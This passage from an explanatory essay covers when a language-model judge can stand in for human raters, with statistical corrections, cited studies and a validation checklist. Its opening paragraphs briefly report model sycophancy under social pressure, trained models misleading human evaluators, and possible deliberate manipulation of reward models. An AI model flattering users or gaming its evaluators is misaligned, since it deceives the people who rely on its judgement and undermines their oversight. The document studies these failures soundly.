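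Sycophancy counts against the fourth premise. When developers ask a model for its judgement, the answer may depend on what the user seems to believe. Bhattacharjee and colleagues cite earlier work in which models gave a correct answer, then changed it under social pressure. Developers can reduce this by hiding the user's opinion from a model that acts as judge, but they can't assume that a model will report the best judgement it can make.

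Experiments on prediction can't show whether a model cares about human values, because a model that shares them and one that only predicts them could give identical answers. In the same way, several pairs of goal and decision rule explained the guest's choice of another crisp. The second premise is about what people wrote, so experiments don't test it either.

The fifth premise is the weakest, because whether human-level judgement is good enough depends on how hard a system optimises against it. The evaluators in Wen and colleagues' study were people, so their judgement was human-level by definition, but they still accepted more wrong answers from the trained models. More time or better tools might have helped them catch some of these errors, but then the standard would be higher than unaided human judgement.

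Moderate optimisation can still be useful. In experiments by Gao and colleagues, the true reward rose before it fell, and larger reward models reduced the later losses. This supports Barnett's expectation that better models will make better specifications, at least for systems like those tested. Gao and colleagues advise caution about extrapolating their curves, which may not hold if models become capable enough to manipulate the reward model deliberately.

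## When may a model's judgement replace a person's?

Most teams use a model judge to decide which drafts to drop, which of two chatbots to buy, or whether a page is ready to publish, rather than to train another model against it. The same judge can be good enough for one of these decisions and not for another, because its errors do more harm in some than in others.

### Four uses and what an error costs

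| Use | What an error costs | What the judge has to get right |
|---|---|---|
| Screening drafts | Passing a bad draft causes trouble later; flagging a good one costs a second look | Nearly all the bad drafts |
| Ranking systems | The team picks the worse system | Its errors must not favour one system |
| Estimating an average | The team misjudges overall quality | Its errors must cancel out, or people must measure them |
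| Deciding a single case | One person gets the wrong decision | Nearly every verdict, including those on unusual cases |

A judge can have a high agreement rate and still be poor at screening out bad items. *Mitigating the Agreeableness Bias in LLM Judge Evaluations*, from AICET, a research centre at the National University of Singapore, describes how 14 models checked feedback on 366 faulty programs written by school pupils. Taken together, the models accepted over 96% of the valid feedback but caught less than 25% of the invalid feedback. If 90% of the feedback is valid, a judge with rates of 96% and 25% is right 89% of the time, yet it accepts three-quarters of the invalid feedback.

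Letting a few judges overrule the rest can help with screening. When AICET rejected any feedback that at least 4 of the 14 judges rejected, its estimates of a model's quality were off by at most 2.8%, compared with 14.8% for a majority vote. AICET calls this rule optimal, probably because four worked best on these data, so another task may need a different number.

Rankings go wrong when a judge is harsher on some systems than on others. Suppose a judge answers 80 of 100 yes-or-no questions correctly. Chatbot A gets those 80 and 5 more right, while chatbot B gets the same 80 and 15 more right. Marked against the judge's answers, A scores 95 because it shares 15 of the judge's mistakes, and B scores 85 because it shares only 5, so the less accurate chatbot ranks higher.

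Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2024), in *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier*, prove that this reversal happens whenever every system gets right everything the judge gets right. They also found a milder version in real data. Llama 3 70B correctly answers 79% of the questions in MMLU, a large multiple-choice test. When they used its answers as the answer key, the order of the ten best models changed a great deal. In the worst case, a judge that agrees with people 85% of the time can reliably rank only systems whose true scores differ by more than 30 points.

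An average can be accurate even if many of the verdicts behind it are wrong. Suppose 95% of a chatbot's answers are good, and a judge approves 95% of them at random. The judge's average is exactly right, and it agrees with people on 90.5% of answers (0.95² + 0.05²), but its verdict on any single answer gives no information about whether that answer is good.

### Correcting an average with 200 human labels

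Prediction-powered inference, which Angelopoulos and colleagues introduced in 2023, combines many model labels with a few human ones. Suppose a model approves 70% of 10,000 product descriptions. People then review another 200, drawn at random from the same source, and approve 60% of them. The model approves 68% of those 200, so it is too generous by 8 points. The corrected estimate is

0.70 + (0.60 − 0.68) = 0.62

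or 62%. The correction is right on average whatever the model's bias, but only if the 200 descriptions are a random sample. If the reviewers chose short descriptions and the model is more generous to long ones, 8 points would be too small a correction.

To find the uncertainty, count an approval as 1 and a rejection as 0. Let N be the number of items that only the model labelled and n the number that people labelled too. Then

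variance of the estimate = Var(model) / N + Var(model − person) / n

With 10,000 model labels, the first term is close to zero, and a million more would barely reduce the uncertainty. Nearly all of it comes from the second term, which depends on how often the model and the people disagree about individual items. The 8-point gap means that the model approved 16 more descriptions than people did, but it doesn't show how often they disagreed. The table compares three ways the gap could have arisen.

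| Approved only by the model | Approved only by people | Standard error with the full correction | Standard error with the best weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 4 | 2.4 points | 2.3 points |
| 28 | 12 | 3.1 points | 2.8 points |
| 40 | 24 | 4.0 points | 3.3 points |

The 200 human labels alone give an estimate of 60% with a standard error of 3.5 points. In the last row, the full correction is therefore worse than ignoring the model. A weight λ avoids this:

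estimate = 0.60 + λ × (0.70 − 0.68)

With λ = 1, this is the full correction, and with λ = 0 it ignores the model. The best value is

λ = Cov(model, person) / ((1 + n/N) × Var(model))

which is about one-third in the last row and moves the estimate to just under 61%. Even in the first row, the 95% margin is nearly 5 points either way.

### A limit on how many labels a judge can save

Dorner and colleagues proved how much any such correction can save. Their theorem covers a system whose answers people would call either good or bad. Let b be the share they would call good, and a the share of answers on which the judge agrees with them. If

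0.5 ≤ a ≤ b

then ρ², the squared correlation between the judge's verdicts and people's, is at most 0.5. The judge can multiply the value of each human label by at most

1 / (1 − ρ²) ≤ 2

A team therefore needs at least half as many human labels as it would without the judge, no matter how many model labels it collects.

The theorem assumes that the team samples answers at random and uses an unbiased method that relies only on the verdicts, not the content of the answers. The condition a ≤ b means the judge is no more accurate at judging than the system is at its task, so the condition makes most sense when judging is about as hard as the task.

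An example shows why the savings are small. Suppose a chatbot answers 90 of 100 questions well, and the judge misjudges ten of the answers. If the judge rejects all ten bad answers and ten good ones, half of its rejections are mistakes. ρ² is then 0.44, and 100 human labels used with the judge are as informative as 180 without it. If the judge instead accepts five bad answers and rejects five good ones, 100 labels are as informative as about 125.

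Dorner and colleagues ran experiments with yes-or-no verdicts on MMLU and MT-Bench. The gain stayed below a factor of two, except when leading models judged the much weaker Llama 2 7B. Dorner and colleagues also cite earlier studies in which the judge rarely added the equivalent of more than 50% extra labels.

A better judge can save more human labels. If it makes half as many mistakes as the system, the upper limit rises from two to four. In the first row of the table above, the model agreed with people on 88% of the descriptions, while people approved only 60%, so the limit of two doesn't apply. With the best weight, the 200 human labels are as useful as about 450 would be without the model. The limit matters most for new systems, which may be better than any available judge.

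### Modelling the judge's errors

A team can also estimate how often the judge makes each kind of error and work backwards. If the judge approves a share t of good items and a share f of bad ones, then

approval rate = b × t + (1 − b) × f

b = (approval rate − f) / (t − f)

*Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) uses both rates in its estimates. This method needs no new human labels for a new system, provided the judge makes errors at the same rates on it. But it works poorly with a judge that approves nearly everything. AICET's rates are t = 0.96 and f = 0.75, so an error of one percentage point in the approval rate shifts the estimate of b by almost five points.

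AICET reduced its largest error to 1.2% with a regression that models the two rates for each judge. Calibrating the regression took five sets of human-labelled feedback and about 200 hours of work. People had labelled only six sets, so calibrating on five left one at a time for testing.

Bridge, a method that Maia Polo, Wang and colleagues (2025) present in *Bridging Human and LLM Judgments*, corrects individual verdicts as well as averages. It assumes that people and the judge respond to the same underlying quality, but that the judge stretches or shrinks the scale and reacts differently to features such as length:

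judge's score = β × human score + γ × features

The researchers first get the judge's probability for each verdict and convert these probabilities to a score. They then fit a regression on human labels to estimate β, γ and the cut-offs between verdicts, which gives a corrected probability for each item. Suppose a judge gives an 80% probability that people will approve a page, which is a log-odds of 1.39. If the regression halves the log-odds and then subtracts 0.4, the corrected probability is 57%.

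Maia Polo and colleagues tested Bridge with six judges and between 20 and 320 human labels. Even without features, it improved both accuracy and the match between probabilities and outcomes. Ordinary logistic regression on the judge's probabilities also helped, and Bridge clearly beat it on only one of the two datasets. Bridge's estimates can be misleading if the relationship it assumes between human and judge scores is wrong.

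The results are another reason to avoid a fixed length penalty. All six judges gave longer answers less credit than people did, so a penalty would have widened the gap.

### Predicting an A/B test from earlier ones

A shop changing a page wants to know how much the change will affect clicks or sales. *Statistical Foundations of LLM-based A/B Testing*, by researchers at Spotify, treats the model's prediction as a surrogate, a measurement that stands in for one that is harder to obtain. Using data from past tests, the team fits a regression that estimates people's behaviour from the model's predictions. They then apply it to the model's predictions for the two versions of the page in a new test. The estimated effect is the difference between the average regression estimates for the two versions.

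The method relies on two assumptions. The first, surrogacy, is that once we know the prediction and other recorded facts, such as headline length, knowing which version a visitor saw gives us no more information about what they will do. This fails if the new page loads three seconds more slowly and the model has only a screenshot. The second, comparability, is that the relationship between predictions and behaviour is the same in the new test as in the old ones. This fails if customers have since learned to ignore countdown clocks.

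The researchers tried the method on 417 Upworthy tests in which only one of the two headlines was a question. GPT-4o mini predicted only 39% of the drop in clicks that questions caused. Calibrating its predictions with a linear regression raised this to 48%, and two more flexible methods raised it to 62% and 68%.

After flexible calibration, about a third of the effect was still missing, so the paper's conclusion that calibration closes the gap is too strong. The paper bases this conclusion on a remaining difference that was no longer statistically significant, but the human effect was uncertain enough to hide a gap of that size.

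A team can test the surrogacy assumption on past tests by checking whether the calibrated predictions are right on average for each version. Failing this check is evidence against the assumption, but passing it doesn't show that the assumption will hold for a new kind of change. The paper therefore recommends considering a small trial with real users, which is more useful when the change is unusual or a wrong decision would be expensive.

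### Does the model represent the group better than one of its members?

*The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge* (Calderon, Reichart and Dror, 2025) presents a yes-or-no test of whether a model may replace human raters. The test needs at least three people to rate the same 50 to 100 items.

Suppose Ana, Ben and Chloe each review the same 100 pages. A researcher sets Ana's reviews aside and checks, page by page, whether she or the model agrees more with Ben and Chloe. Say the model does better on 15 pages, Ana does better on 20, and they tie on 65. If ties count for both, the model is at least as good as Ana on 80% of pages, and she is at least as good as the model on 85%.

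The model costs less, so the test subtracts an allowance, ε, from Ana's figure. Calderon and colleagues used 0.2 for experts, 0.15 for skilled raters and 0.1 for crowd workers. With an ε of 0.2, the model's 80% has to beat 65%, and it does so significantly (p is about 0.007). With 0.1, it has to beat 75%, and the difference could easily be due to chance (p is about 0.2). The researcher repeats this for Ben and Chloe, corrects for running several tests, and accepts the model if it wins against at least half of the people, so a model can pass even if every person did slightly better.

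Calderon and colleagues tried six models from 2024 or earlier on ten datasets. On nine of them, at least one model passed the test with some form of prompt, but without examples in the prompt, no model passed on MT-Bench or on a set of summaries. Results also varied within tasks. For example, models rating images of skin lesions passed on questions about colour but did poorly on questions about shape.

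Passing the test shows that a model is about as good as one more rater, which may not be very good. GPT-4o passed on a task of naming the relationship between two words, although it matched the majority on only 38% of items. Pairs of people agreed on 33%. Weak raters make the test easier to pass, so the choice of raters matters as much as the choice of model.

### Letting the judge abstain

A team can run a model judge ten times on each page, accept the verdict when at least nine votes agree, and send the other pages to a person. This rule saves work if the accepted verdicts are more accurate than the rest.

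A lopsided vote can be wrong because one judge repeats the same mistake or several judges share it, so a team has to check whether confident predictions are right more often. In Dooskin's A/B tests, confident predictions at first seemed more accurate, but a separate check of unanimous predictions didn't confirm this.

A judge's confidence is calibrated if it matches how often the judge is right. For example, about 80% of the verdicts it gives with 80% confidence should be correct. To check this, Maia Polo and colleagues sorted items by the predicted probability of a verdict, split them into ten equal groups, and compared each group's average probability with how often people gave that verdict. If a judge gives 50 pages about a 90% chance of approval and people approve only 35, the actual rate is 70%. A team using the judge can then correct the probabilities or set a stricter threshold.

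The team should choose the threshold on one set of pages and test it on another set large enough to estimate the judge's accuracy precisely. If the judge is right on 45 of 50 confident verdicts, its true accuracy could still be anywhere from about 79% to 96%.

Dorner and colleagues warn that abstention can distort comparisons between systems. Suppose two chatbots each give 70 good answers and 30 bad ones. The judge rejects all 30 of the first chatbot's bad answers because the mistakes are obvious, but abstains on the second's because they are subtle. If the team counts only the judge's verdicts, the first chatbot scores 70% and the second 100%. People therefore have to judge the answers on which the judge abstained, and the team has to include those answers in the score.

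### When people disagree for good reason

The alternative annotator test is hard to pass when people disagree a lot, because the remaining raters provide no consistent standard. Calderon and colleagues see this as partly useful, since it can reveal unclear instructions or unqualified raters. A short discussion can help distinguish these problems from real differences in taste, as it did for the AI safety researchers who scored proposals.

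If people really do disagree, a majority label loses information. Calderon and colleagues prove that the ideal judge under their test always gives the majority label for categories and the average score for numerical scales. If 60 of every 100 customers like a countdown clock and 40 hate it, this judge would approve the clock every time and easily pass the test, but its verdicts would not show that 40 customers hate the clock.

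A team can instead ask the model to predict how opinions will split, and compare this with the real split, overall and for each group it cares about. If people actually split 60 to 40, a prediction of 60 to 40 would be more accurate than one of 100 to 0. Simulated users often get the split wrong, so the team has to check it with real people.

Even when a model can predict how customers will divide over the clock, someone at the shop has to decide whether annoying 40% of them is acceptable, and that person should be accountable for the decision. Specifications are simpler in this respect, because the author's verdict is the right one even if other readers would prefer something else.

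### Validating a judge of pages or specifications

Some checks on a model judge need no human labels. *Screening LLM Judges Without Ground Truth* (DeShong, Kannan and colleagues, 2026) describes a six-stage procedure and applies it to a model that coaches dental hygiene students. The researchers define what to measure, then look for missing or constant scores, compare small local judges with large commercial ones, test whether judges favour related models, and check whether the final choice depends on which judge is used. The procedure exposed answers that had been cut off and reports of invented facts that came from only one judge.

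DeShong and colleagues haven't carried out the sixth stage, which compares the judges with experts, so their judges remain unvalidated. Their rule for this stage would keep a judge whose agreement with experts is "not distinguishable" from the experts' agreement with one another. With few items, the uncertainty would be so large that even a poor judge could pass. The alternative annotator test is safer here because it requires positive evidence that the model is good enough.

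A team that wants a model to review its pages or specifications could proceed as follows.

1. Write down which decision the model will make, whose verdict counts, and what each kind of error costs. For a specification, the verdict that counts is the author's opinion of the finished result. For sales, it is the result of an A/B test, not a colleague's opinion.
2. Draw a random sample of real pages or specifications. Add extra bad ones if they are rare, and allow for this when estimating averages. If the judge catches all 30 bad pages in a sample, it could still be missing up to about 10% of them.
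3. Where the standard is a group's opinion, have at least three suitable people judge 50 to 100 items independently, without seeing the model's verdicts. Measure how far they agree, and find out why they disagree.
4. Use part of the sample to choose the model, prompt, rubric and confidence threshold. Then fix them, along with the result that would count as a pass.
5. Check for missing or cut-off output, for verdicts that change when the order of two pages changes, and for scores that hardly vary.
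6. Test the judge on the rest of the sample, using the measure that fits the decision. For screening, this is the share of bad pages it catches. Compare it with simple rules, such as approving everything, and report results separately for each type of page.
7. Let the model decide alone only where it passed. Send uncertain, unusual and costly cases to a person, and let people appeal against its decisions.
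8. Keep having people judge a small random sample, including items on which the model is confident. Repeat the validation when the model, the prompt or the kind of page changes.
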